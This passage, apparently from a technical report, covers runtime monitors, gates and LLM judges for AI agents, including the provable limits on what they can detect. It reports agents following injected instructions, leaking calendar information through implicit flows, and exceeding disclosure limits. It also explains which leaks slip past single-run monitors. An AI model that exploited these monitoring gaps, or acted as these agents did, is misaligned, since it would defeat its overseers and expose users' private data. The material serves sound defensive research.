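With ε = 0.1, the factor is e^0.1, or about 1.105. Changing Ana's record can therefore make any published result at most about 10.5% more likely, so readers can learn little about her from the result.

These guarantees add up. The probability of a series of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer given the earlier ones. If ten releases each have the guarantee 0.1, changing Ana's record multiplies each of the ten probabilities by at most e^0.1. It therefore multiplies the probability of the whole series by at most:

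```
(e^0.1)^10 = e^1.0 ≈ 2.72
```

Ten releases at 0.1 each have a joint guarantee of at most 1.0, even if someone chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

But each guarantee must hold whatever the earlier answers were, which usually means that each release needs new noise. Suppose the office publishes a total plus noise, with a guarantee of 0.1, and later publishes the noise itself. The noise alone reveals nothing about anyone's salary, so its guarantee, taken separately, is 0. Yet anyone can now subtract the noise from the first release to get the exact total, just as XOR with the mask recovers the masked bit.

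Differential privacy also works poorly for small groups. If salaries can be as high as 100,000, the standard method for reaching ε = 0.1 adds noise with an average size of 1,000,000, twice the payroll of Ana's team. Nobody could work out her salary from the difference between two such totals, but the totals would be useless. The same noise would hardly affect the total for a company with 100,000 employees.

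### Proofs beforehand and a counter during the run

Differential privacy suggests how to divide the work. Before the system runs, someone proves a maximum cost for each kind of release. This proof has to compare databases that differ in one record, so it is out of reach for a check that sees only the real one. During the run, a simple counter is enough:

```
at the start:             spent = 0
on a release of cost c:   if spent + c ≤ limit, allow it and add c to spent;
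                          otherwise block it
```

The rule that `spent` must never exceed the limit is a safety property, and the counter enforces it just as the bit `seen` enforced the read-then-write policy. With a limit of 1.0, the counter allows ten releases at 0.1 and blocks the eleventh. If the amounts added to `spent` are fixed in advance, the decision to allow or block a release doesn't depend on the secret data, so a refusal reveals nothing about that data.

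The counter is reliable only if the proofs of each action's cost are sound. If someone assigned each of the masked bit's two outputs a cost of 0 because each is harmless alone, the counter would allow both. The counter must also cover everyone who might share what they learn. If two agents can each release 1.0 from the same payroll to the same readers, those readers may receive 2.0, so the limit must apply to the payroll rather than to each agent.

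## What can a monitor that watches a single run enforce?

The counter `spent` and the bit `seen` are each part of an *execution monitor*, a mechanism that watches one run as it happens and can stop it. Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, which are properties whose violations can always be identified from a finite initial part of the run. Confidentiality is not a safety property, so no execution monitor can enforce it exactly. A monitor can still guarantee confidentiality by enforcing a stricter rule, and some mechanisms do better by using more information than a single run contains.

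### Why monitors enforce only safety properties

An execution monitor receives each step just before the program takes it, and ends the run if the step would break the policy. It has no information about what the program will do next, or about what it would have done with other inputs. Schneider's result follows from these limits:

1. The monitor has only the current run, so its verdict can't depend on other runs. The policy must therefore be a trace property.
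2. The program might stop at any moment. If the run so far breaks the policy, the monitor has to end it now, even if a later step would have put things right.
3. The monitor must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Confidentiality already fails the first, as the room booking showed.

Monitors can't enforce every safety property either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A violation can be detected in finite time, but the monitor can't prevent it because it can't stop time from passing. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor could end the run before the limit. Even the read-then-write check works only if someone has identified every way the program can send data out, including obscure ones.

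Execution monitors do compose. Two monitors watching the same program together enforce both policies, because ending a run early can't break a safety property. But removing runs from a system can create a confidentiality leak, so a monitor that ends some runs and not others can itself reveal a secret.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one. Ligatti and colleagues (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, then proved that these monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. One example is the rule that a program that does anything must eventually write an audit record. No finite beginning breaks this rule for good, because the record could still come. The monitor enforces it by holding actions back:

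| The program attempts | The monitor releases |
|---|---|
| delete a file | nothing |
| send a report | nothing |
| write the audit record | all three actions, in order |

If the audit record never comes, the other actions never take effect, and a run in which nothing happens complies with the rule.

The method works when every compliant infinite run keeps reaching points where the run so far complies, and every non-compliant infinite run eventually stops reaching them. Ligatti and colleagues call such policies *renewal properties*. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property. A program may open file 2 before closing file 1, open file 3 before closing file 2, and so on forever. It closes every file, but after it opens the first one, at least one file is always open, so the monitor would never release anything.

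Holding an action back also requires that the program can continue without a response from outside. A monitor can hold database changes until a transaction is complete, but it can't hold an email until after the program has received a reply, because nobody can reply to an email that hasn't been sent.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves a version of this limitation for AI agents that use tools. Suppose a policy requires every payment to be confirmed eventually. A monitor can enforce this policy if it can hold each payment until the confirmation arrives. If the payment takes effect at once and nobody can reverse it, the monitor has no correct choice. Allowing the payment violates the policy if the confirmation never comes, and blocking it interrupts a valid run if the confirmation would have come. A designer could instead require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property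 but a different policy.

Edit automata face the same obstacle to enforcing confidentiality. They still process one run at a time, so they can enforce only trace properties, as Ligatti and colleagues point out.

### Implicit flows

An *implicit flow* is a leak through which action a program chooses, not through the data the action carries. The room booking is an example. Implicit flows are hard to monitor because the revealing event may be something that didn't happen. In this program, h is a secret bit and y starts as a Low variable:

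```
y := 0
if h = 1 then y := 1
publish y
```

Suppose a monitor labels a variable High whenever a test on High data leads the program to assign it a value, and ends the run before the program publishes anything High. The program starts with y equal to 0 and labeled Low, changes y only if the High variable h is 1, and then publishes y. If h is 1, the monitor labels y High and ends the run, so the Low user sees nothing. If h is 0, y stays Low and the user sees 0. A user who sees nothing therefore knows that h is 1.

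In the run with h = 0, the monitor has nothing to object to, because a harmless program could take exactly the same steps.

A stricter rule closes the leak:

```
never publish High data, or anything computed from it
after any test on High data, publish nothing more to Low users
```

This works for deterministic programs. Two runs with the same Low inputs but different secrets follow the same instructions and publish the same Low values until the first test on High data. After the test, neither publishes anything to Low users, so their Low outputs are equal. The monitor can enforce the rule because the rule depends only on the run so far. Schneider notes that all execution monitors that claim to prevent information flow enforce rules that imply confidentiality but are not equivalent to it.

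The price is false alarms. In the following program, `note` is a High variable that the program never publishes:

```
if h = 1 then note := 1
publish 0
```

Low users would see 0 whatever the value of h, but the stricter rule blocks the output because the program has tested h. An office agent under this rule could not send anything to the team after making any decision based on the personnel file.

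### Using more than one run

A monitor can get more information by recording runs and comparing them. Finkbeiner describes tools such as RVHyper that store earlier runs and check them against each new run as it progresses. Two finite runs are enough to violate a 2-safety requirement, so the tool tracks every pair of runs and reports a violation when a pair reaches a forbidden combination. If the office agent receives the same request on two Mondays but books different rooms after reading lists of different lengths, the comparison exposes the leak.

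By then, the first booking is already in the calendar. The agent may also never receive two requests similar enough to compare. If the agent's choices are partly random, it may book different rooms even when the list hasn't changed, causing a false alarm. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since 1,000 runs form 499,500 pairs. The tools can, however, skip many redundant comparisons and store shared beginnings only once.

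A monitor can also use the program's text. When h is 0 in the first program above, the text shows that the other branch would have changed y. The monitor can then label y High for either value of h, so Low users see nothing either way. In the second program, the text shows that neither branch affects anything Low, so the monitor can allow the output. This analysis is harder with an AI agent, because a language model's choices don't come from a readable list of branches.

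*Secure multi-execution*, which Devriese and Piessens proposed in 2010, avoids the need to detect leaks. It runs two copies of the program:

1. The Low copy receives the real Low inputs, but a fixed dummy value in place of each High input.
2. The High copy receives all the real inputs.
3. Low users receive outputs only from the Low copy, and High users only from the High copy.

The Low copy never received the secret, so its outputs can't depend on it. If a deterministic program was already secure, Low users get the same outputs as before. The table compares these mechanisms on the two programs, with 0 as the dummy value for h:

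| Mechanism | Leaky program, h = 0 | Leaky program, h = 1 | Harmless program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Labels based on the current run | 0 | nothing | 0 |
| No Low output after a High test | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Labels based on both branches | nothing | nothing | 0 |
| Secure multi-execution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Secure multi-execution needs roughly twice the computation, and the Low copy must never wait for the High copy, or its delays could reveal something about the secret data. Secure multi-execution also blocks deliberate releases, so declassification needs a separate mechanism. For example, a Low copy that has only a dummy password can't report whether a user's real password is correct. An office agent's Low copy would book the room and write to the team without ever having the redundancy list, as intended, but it couldn't pass on details from the list that the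 manager wanted to share.

### What a gate can enforce for an agent

Ray returns to single runs and asks which policies a *gate*, a monitor that allows or blocks each tool call before it takes effect, can enforce on an agent. The gate must never let a violation through, and must never interfere with a compliant run. Ray first assumes that the gate can rely on a fixed set of *predicates*, yes-or-no facts such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. It can then enforce a policy exactly if the policy permits at least one run and meets two conditions:

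1. The policy is a safety property.
2. The gate's memory and predicates are enough to determine, at every step, whether the run would still comply after the proposed action.

The first condition is necessary for much the same reason as in Schneider's result. If a policy is not a safety property, some infinite run breaks it even though every beginning of that run could still lead to a compliant one. The gate has to allow each action in the bad run, because otherwise it would interfere with a compliant run, so it allows the whole bad run. Ray proves that choosing at random or replacing actions doesn't let the gate enforce anything beyond safety properties.

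Ray's worked example is a daily limit on transfers to each recipient. The gate keeps a separate counter for each recipient and day. With a limit of 500, it would behave like this:

| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 300 to Ben | 0 | allow | 300 |
| Monday, 250 to Ben | 300 | block | 300 |
| Monday, 200 to Ben | 300 | allow | 500 |
| Monday, 400 to Carla | 0 | allow | 400 |
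| Tuesday, 100 to Ben | 0 | allow | 100 |

The gate needs a clock that the agent can't change, but it doesn't need to understand what the transfers are for.

The blocked transfer leaves the counter unchanged because no money moved. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, warns that a monitor that records a blocked attempt as a permanent violation may reject every later request, including valid ones. Resetting the monitor after each block would be no better, because it would erase the record of the 300 that Ben had already received.

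Ferrando also sets out conditions under which blocking prevents violations. Every effect must pass through the gate, a missing or failed verdict must block the action, and the gate must finish handling one action before it checks the next. Suppose Ben has received 300 and the agent starts two transfers of 200 to him at once. If both checks read the counter before either transfer updates it, both will pass, and Ben will have 700.

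The information a monitor receives matters as much as its memory. Ferrando proves that a monitor can give exact answers only if any two histories it can't tell apart require the same answer. If it receives "approved" without the name of the task, it can't tell whether the approval was for this task or another. It can avoid a miss by rejecting the request in both cases, but then it raises a false alarm when the approval was for this task.

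A gate can easily enforce some kinds of policy that no algorithm can reliably analyse in advance. Suppose a policy language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. Ray shows that no algorithm can decide, for every policy in this language, whether it could ever block anything. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so one can write a policy that blocks an action only if the imitated program halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts. A gate can still enforce the policy by updating the counters at each step.

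The transfer limit avoids this difficulty because its counters never decrease and the gate compares them only with a fixed number. Once a counter would exceed the limit, its exact value no longer matters. Recipients don't affect one another's counters, so an analysis needs to consider only one recipient.

### When a language model is the judge

Other policies depend on facts that no simple rule can determine, such as Ray's example of a ban on emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A language model can act as a *judge* by giving each action a risk score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Ray uses a standard statistical result to show that, for any fixed information, there is a best possible trade-off between the two. Combining several judges can't improve on that trade-off unless they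 add information. Even a perfect judge of this policy would allow the room booking, since a booking contains no personal data.

To measure the trade-off, Ray had 23 models score the risk of 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that encounter malicious instructions. The set had 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Given a random user task and a random attacker's goal, a model would score the attacker's goal as riskier between 66% and 86% of the time, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently better.

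Ray then set the thresholds to keep the miss rate below a target. With a target of 5%, the gate blocked everything for all 23 judges. This was due more to the shortage of data than to the judges. The method needs at least 19 violations to set a threshold for that target, and using half of the 35 for testing left too few. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. The judges received only the instruction, without the tool calls or the earlier part of the run, so they might do better with more context.

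Another of Ray's experiments tested the value of context. It used 123 pairs in which the proposed tool call and the text of the instruction were identical. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which had no authority to give instructions. Because the actions are the same, a judge that receives only the action can't do better than chance. With the context, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorized call as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. Given the same context, a version with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108, and one with 0.5 billion never told the two apart.

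These tests used fixed inputs, whereas an attacker can also reword what the judge reads to make a violation look harmless.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

When a gate blocks an agent's action, the agent may try something else, and recordings of runs without a gate can't show this. Ray proves it with two simple systems, A and B. In both, the first action may be a violation, and the judge's score doesn't indicate whether it is. If the gate allows that action, both systems then propose something harmless. If the gate blocks it, A still does, but B may propose a new violation.

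Suppose each possible violation occurs with probability one half. A gate that must never miss a violation has to block the first action in both systems, and in B it must also block the next action. On average, it blocks 0.5 compliant actions per run in A and 1 in B. But runs without the gate look the same in both systems, so nobody can tell from recordings of those runs which system would have twice as many false alarms.

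Ray also calculated how much it helps a gate to remember what it has blocked. In an artificial example with two steps, a blocked agent tries again. The new proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked one had a high risk score, but only 2% of the time if it had a low one. The judge gives the new proposal the same score in both cases, so only the earlier score distinguishes them. If at most 5% of runs may contain a violation, the best gates block this many compliant proposals per run on average:

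| What the gate can use | Compliant proposals blocked per run |
|---|---|
| The whole history | 0.551 |
| The current score and the step number | 0.863 |
| The current score and one fixed threshold | 1.137 |

For a test on a working agent, Ray ran a small Qwen model on AgentDojo tasks in which the data contained malicious instructions. There were 949 runs without a gate and as many with each of two gates:

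| Gate | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |

The gates used different thresholds, so this is not a fair comparison of the two models. The gate with the smaller judge stopped most attacks, but mainly by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, this gate reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The other gate's effect on attacks was too small to rule out chance.

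Ray then repeated 389 of the tasks to compare individual runs with and without each gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Blocking an action may lead the agent into a different attack, but the data don't establish this, although Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof. When the agent ran without a gate on the same 389 tasks, 45 attacks succeeded the first time and 38 the second, so its behaviour varied even without a gate. Comparing two sets of ungated runs task by task would show how many of these differences are due to chance.

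### How errors accumulate

Even a small error rate per action becomes large over a long run. Suppose a check wrongly blocks 1% of compliant actions, and its errors at different steps are independent. A compliant run of 100 steps passes without interruption only if the check is right every time:

```
P(no interruption)           = 0.99^100      ≈ 0.37
P(at least one interruption) = 1 − 0.99^100  ≈ 0.63
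```

So about 63% of compliant runs are interrupted at least once. Reducing this to 5% would require lowering the false-alarm rate per action to about 0.05%.

Ray gives the corresponding formula for misses. If a fraction q of the proposed actions are violations and the judge misses a fraction β of them, the probability that at least one violation gets through in H steps is:

```
1 − (1 − qβ)^H
```

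If 1% of actions are violations and the judge misses 10% of those, the chance of missing at least one violation is 0.1% per step and about 9.5% over 100 steps.

Both calculations assume that errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful for an agent. A judge that misunderstands a task may raise a false alarm at every step of that task and none elsewhere. In the extreme case, a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt only 1% of runs, but at every step. If every run had 100 steps and exactly one false alarm, the same rate would interrupt every run. Blocking an action can also change how many steps the agent takes and what it proposes, so the error rate per action is not enough to predict how many runs will fail.

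## What do these results imply for judging an agent's actions one by one?

A per-action check can block a harm every time if the proposed action is enough to identify it. It can't recognise other harms without information about the current state, the earlier part of the run, or even other runs.

### What a check needs to know

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooking assistant that finds recipes and orders ingredients. If the assistant never has a reason to record sound, any command that turns on the microphone is a violation, and a check can detect it from the command alone.

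A command to delete a file is harder to judge, because it may tidy up the user's own files or destroy somebody else's. Judging it requires knowing who owns the file at the moment of deletion. Siu and colleagues mention attacks in which an agent verifies a file's owner, then someone replaces the file before the agent uses it.

In another of their examples, an agent copies a sensitive file into a repository, the folder that holds a project's code. Later it runs `chmod -R 777 repo`, which lets every account on the machine read and change everything in that folder. Copying the file exposes nothing if the folder is private at the time, and opening the folder would reveal no secret if it held only public code. Together the two actions expose the file, so checking the second requires information about the first.

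| What the check needs | Example of a harm |
|---|---|
| The action alone | A cooking assistant turns on the microphone |
| The action and the current state | An agent deletes a file that belongs to someone else |
| The history of the run | An agent copies a sensitive file into a repository and later opens the repository to everyone |
| Several runs | A scheduling assistant offers different times depending on why its user is busy |

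Whether a check needs the history or only the current state depends on what the state records. If every file in the repository is labeled, the check can look for sensitive files when the agent asks to open the folder to all users. If the agent has pasted a sensitive file's contents into a new, unlabeled file, the check needs a record of where the text came from. A designer could also ban `chmod -R 777` outright. That rule needs only the action, but it causes false alarms for repositories with no sensitive files.

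The history may also need to cover more than one session. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that comes across an administrator's credentials while debugging on day 1 and uses them for an unrelated task on day 5. A check that starts over each session would miss this, as would a benchmark that clears the agent's memory between tasks.

A check can have the history and still not use it well. One test that Siu and colleagues propose takes the whole trajectory as input, but it checks only whether each action serves the user's task. Copying the file and opening the folder may both serve the task, and so both would pass. Siu and colleagues point out that the test doesn't account for how changes to the environment accumulate.

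Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, measured the value of a simple record of the past. Their monitor stores the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. From earlier runs, it estimates how likely the agent is to commit a violation within the next few steps. They compared it with a language model that judged each step, using 72 test runs, of which 38 contained a violation:

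| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model that receives only the current step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Model that also receives the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Monitor with a record of the whole run | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The comparison favours the monitor with the record, because it uses much the same rules that produced most of the labels for the runs. Those rules depend on which tool the agent used and how sensitive its files were, but not on what it wrote. An email sent after the agent reads a confidential file can therefore count as a violation even if the email contains nothing confidential, and a judge that correctly approved it would be scored as wrong.

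Still, the direction of the result is plausible, and many current monitors have little memory. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that run-time monitors offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety improvements, but that they guarantee safety only for one step or a short sequence of steps.

### The scheduling assistant

A longer memory doesn't help with the last example in the first table, which comes from Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. A user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting next week and lets it share when she is free or busy. She hasn't agreed to let it reveal why she is busy. The assistant reads her calendar, works out which slots are free, and offers one. Consider two possible runs:

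| | Run a | Run b |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a time for a team meeting | The same |
| Free and busy slots | The same | The same |
| Reason for one busy slot | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| The assistant offers | Slot 10 | Slot 11 |

Both offers are acceptable, since both slots are free. But if the assistant offers slot 11 because of the interview, a colleague who knows its habits can infer that there is an interview. The message includes no text from the private part of the calendar, so this is an implicit flow, like the office agent's room booking.

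Pandey and colleagues state the requirement as a condition on pairs of runs:

```
for all runs t and t′ that the assistant can produce:
    if    low(t) = low(t′)  and  D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′))
    then  α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))
```

Here low(t) is the declared purpose and any other Low inputs, hi(t) is the sensitive context that the assistant may read, and obs(t) is what the assistant discloses. D selects the part of the context that the purpose allows the disclosure to depend on, in this case which slots are free. α keeps the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy: the slots offered, any reason given, the level of detail, and the recipient. It discards other details, such as the greeting.

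The condition requires the assistant to offer the same thing in any two runs that have the same purpose and the same free slots. Runs a and b break this condition, which is a form of noninterference with declassification, like the one in the PIN example.

Someone has to choose D and α, which Pandey and colleagues concede can take substantial human judgment in realistic workflows. Suppose the user would like the assistant to avoid the hour after an interview, in case it runs late. The offer then depends on the reason with her approval, so D should include that part of the reason. If D omits it, an auditor would report behavior she wanted as a leak.

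Purpose is one of five conditions in their overall policy. The others cover whether actions stay within the user's task, where the data came from, how much disclosure the user has consented to, and whether delegated authority is still valid. A monitor that checks one run at a time can enforce most of these if it has the right information. It can also track labelled data by erring on the side of caution, which causes some false alarms.

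### Why no single run shows the leak

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor of single runs detects no violation of the purpose condition if it never raises a false alarm. The proof is short:

1. Take any run t, and imagine a system that can produce only t.
2. This system meets the purpose condition, because the only comparison is between t and itself.
3. A monitor with no false alarms must accept every run of a system that complies, so it must accept t.
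4. We chose t freely, so the monitor accepts every run and detects nothing.

The proof holds however much memory or intelligence the monitor has. Even a monitor that reads the whole calendar, including the reason for each busy slot, and every step the assistant takes has no grounds to reject run b, because the run would look the same if the assistant ignored the reason.

A system with only one possible run is artificial. A more natural example is an assistant that always offers slot 11 when these slots are free, whatever the user is doing in the other slots. This assistant complies and can produce run b.

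They also find that the purpose condition requires comparing runs when two runs can agree on everything the purpose allows and still differ in what they disclose. If the free slots completely determined the disclosure, nothing could leak and there would be no need to compare runs. But most useful assistants have some freedom, since several slots may be equally suitable.

### Assistants that act at random

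A language model often chooses its output partly at random, so the same calendar may lead to slot 10 today and slot 11 tomorrow. The condition on pairs, like observational determinism, would reject an assistant that harmlessly picks at random between two free slots. Pandey and colleagues therefore use a condition on probabilities for such assistants. With the purpose and the free slots fixed, the probability of each possible offer must not depend on the reasons.

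Compare two assistants that can both offer either slot:

| | Chance of slot 11 if the busy slot is an ordinary meeting | Chance of slot 11 if it is an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 50% | 50% |
| Leaky assistant | 10% | 90% |

A monitor that observes one offer of slot 11 can't determine which assistant made it, so it may flag the careful assistant or miss the leaky one. Pandey and colleagues extend this argument to any single observation, so no monitor that observes only one run can always decide correctly.

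Comparing runs still gives evidence, but no longer a proof. In 100 runs with an ordinary meeting and 100 with an interview, the careful assistant would offer slot 11 about 50 times in each group, while the leaky one would offer it about 10 times in the first group and 90 in the second. Counts of 10 and 90 would be very strong evidence of a leak, although the careful assistant could produce them by an extraordinary coincidence. A leaky assistant with probabilities of 49.9% and 50.1% would be almost impossible to recognise from 200 runs. For any number of runs, some leaky assistants are too similar to careful ones to distinguish reliably.

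Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, shows that if a secret changes the probability of an output by ε, a reliable test needs a number of runs proportional to 1/ε². Ignoring constants, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 runs in each group, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes roughly 10,000.

### Is this McCullough's problem again?

Pandey and colleagues cite McCullough and present their result as a version, for agents, of the fact that security properties need not compose. McCullough's counterexamples depend on feedback, so they may apply to agents only if an agent and its tools have a feedback connection.

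An agent and its environment seem to be connected by feedback, as McLean defines it, because each receives the other's output. In the model that Siu and colleagues use, the agent chooses an action based on the task, its memory and everything that has happened so far. The environment then changes its state and returns an observation, which influences the agent's next action. The claim that this is feedback is an inference from the definitions, and McCullough did not prove it about agents.

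If the inference is right, an agent and a tool can each be secure and still leak a secret together. For example, the tool could be the encryption machine described earlier, and the agent could be the system that holds the secret bit. The agent's reply would cancel the tool's random bit, so the tool would publish the secret.

But feedback doesn't explain the scheduling leak. The assistant reads the calendar once and sends an offer, and the calendar never has to respond to anything the assistant did. The assistant fails the purpose condition by itself, whereas McCullough's result begins with two systems that each satisfy the security property. The proof about single runs also doesn't involve any connection between systems.

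The analogy matters more to someone who hopes to certify an agent and each of its tools separately. Certificates that guarantee only generalized noninterference may not cover the agent and its tools working together. A property such as restrictiveness, which still holds when components feed outputs back to each other, would avoid this problem, but someone would have to show that a language model satisfies it.

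### What judges and agents did in tests

Pandey and colleagues gave the two scheduling runs to nine language models acting as judges. They wrote ten versions of the scenario, with different slots, reasons and wording, and repeated each three times. The judges first assessed the three actions in each run one at a time. Later they received both runs together. Each number below is out of 30, and a judge "blocks" a case if it blocks at least one action:

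| Judge | Blocks the leaking pair, one action at a time | Blocks a pair without a leak, one action at a time | Flags the leak when shown both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-max and Qwen3-30B (each) | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Eight of the nine judges never blocked a leaking run when they judged it step by step. Kimi did so three times, but it also blocked a harmless case once, so those three blocks were probably due to general caution. All nine blocked an obvious violation, forwarding information to an outsider, 30 times out of 30, so they weren't approving everything.

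Approving the individual actions was correct, since none was improper by itself. The experiment therefore illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. Llama's score of 17 is more informative because it shows that a judge given both runs can still miss the difference. The results don't include how often judges falsely report a leak when comparing two runs without one, which matters as much for practical use.

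The same thing happened in a scheduling workflow built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents. For each action, a guard checked tool permissions, purpose labels, the origin of data, and consent. It allowed all three actions in both runs, although the offers differed. A program that compared the runs flagged the leak. Pandey and colleagues also built a tool, AL-SYNTH, that generates minimal sequences or pairs of runs that a given monitor would miss.

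Another experiment used a live agent and a violation that one run is enough to reveal. The user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure from a calendar, and the agent could exceed the limit through several disclosures that were each permitted. The table shows how many runs out of 60 exceeded it:

| Guard | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 0 |
| Checks each action against the user's purpose | 20 | 0 |
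| Keeps track of the total disclosed | 0 | 0 |

The difference between 22 and 20 is well within chance. The guard that tracked the total also let through all 120 control runs, in which the agent had done nothing wrong. This guard works for the same reason as the counter `spent`. No such counter can enforce the purpose condition, so the guard's success is not evidence about that condition.

Pandey and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a purpose leak by keeping the free slots the same and changing only the hidden reason. They found no leak in 80 episodes. They calculate, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most 3.7% per episode. That rate is hard to interpret because a purpose leak is a difference between groups of episodes, not an event in a single episode. A small difference in probabilities could easily go unnoticed in 80 episodes.

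Their first analysis reported a leak. But when they examined the raw outputs, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions. The software had counted a word that happened to appear more often in one condition. This difference was real but irrelevant to the policy, so the verdict depended on the choice of α.

Finally, they surveyed six guardrails, ranging from a person who approves each tool call to systems such as Fides and CaMeL that track information through a run. They divided violations into eight classes and found that the guardrails could cover anywhere from none to seven of them. None covered the purpose condition. They rated the guardrails from published designs without running them and resolved doubts in each design's favor, so a real implementation may well cover fewer classes. Running the guardrails would not change the conclusion about the purpose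 condition unless a guardrail compared runs or accepted false alarms.

### Many harms show in one run

By the same count, seven of the eight classes don't require comparing runs. *VIGIL* (2026), which enforces the rules that come with packaged agent skills, describes those rules as naturally taking the form of safety properties, which also don't require comparing runs. One common rule is that an action may happen only after a particular check.

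Privacy violations can be visible in one run too. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) records the data each tool receives and counts every private item the agent wasn't authorised to send. This method would catch an assistant that writes "confidential interview" in a meeting request, but not one that offers slot 11 because of the interview.

We don't know how often real assistants leak in this second way. The scheduling tests were synthetic, the nine judges were not acting as agents, and the behaviour tests covered only a few models. Pandey and colleagues say the next step is to test realistic tasks with many tools. The theorem holds regardless of these experiments, but its practical importance depends on them.

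### Accepting some false alarms

The theorem also assumes a monitor that never raises a false alarm, and it defines false alarms broadly. Even the message "She has a confidential interview at 9" doesn't violate the purpose condition by itself, because an assistant that wrote the same sentence every week, true or not, would comply. A monitor that blocks the message therefore raises a false alarm under the theorem's definition. But nobody would deploy an assistant that wrote that sentence every week, so in practice this false alarm does no harm.

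Xu replaces the all-or-nothing result with a measure of how well a monitor of single runs could do. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of two rates: the share of leaking runs that the monitor blocks and the share of clean runs that it approves. Guessing gives 50%. The best possible score is:

```
best balanced accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × TV
```

The *total variation distance* (TV) measures how different clean and leaking runs look. It is the largest difference between the probability of a set of outcomes in a clean run and its probability in a leaking run. If TV is 0, the two kinds of run look the same and no monitor can beat guessing, while a TV of 1 means a perfect monitor is possible.

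Suppose a careful assistant chooses between slots 10 and 11 by a fair coin toss, while a leaky one offers slot 11 when there is an interview and slot 10 otherwise. The monitor sees only the offer. If there is an interview in half of all weeks, both assistants offer slot 11 half the time, so the total variation distance (TV) between their offers is 0. If there is an interview in only 10% of weeks, the leaky assistant offers slot 11 in 10% of its runs and the careful one in 50%, so TV is 0.4 and the best balanced accuracy is 70%. To reach that accuracy, the monitor must block every offer of slot 10, which blocks 90% of the leaky assistant's runs and half of the careful one's.

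So a monitor that accepts some errors can detect subtle leaks, up to a limit that depends on the situation. Xu also found that language models may fall well short of that limit. In one test, an assistant answered customers' questions about their own records, and a leak was a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. TV was 1, and a 20-line program scored 100%, but nine models averaged only 60.9%. For the seven models that Xu tested further, adding a sentence that told them to check the kind of value raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%, so their poor results were largely due to a lack of instructions on what to look for.

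### Comparing runs in practice

In Xu's main experiment, the leaked value belonged to another customer but looked just as plausible as the right one. A second run repeated the request with the other customer's data changed. If the answer changed too, it must have depended on that data. Xu varied what the judges received and whether they had an explicit rule for comparing values:

| What the judge received | Balanced accuracy without the rule | With the rule |
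|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining the second run |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

Asking a judge to imagine the second run did not work. The imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess among the four possible values. The models mostly repeated the value they had already seen.

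The last row, which covers six of the models, also shows that some harms that seem relational can be detected from the current state alone. A check that can look up the customer's address can detect that the assistant gave the wrong one without comparing a second run. The choice between slots 10 and 11, however, has no correct answer to look up.

A comparison also has to allow for harmless differences. Xu had judges compare either only the requested value or the entire response:

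| What the judge compared | Leaks in the requested value detected | Leaks elsewhere in the response detected | Clean responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested value | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Everything | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

For the scheduling assistant, comparing only the slots would miss a leak through the wording, but comparing every word would flag most harmless rephrasing. Choosing α involves the same difficulty.

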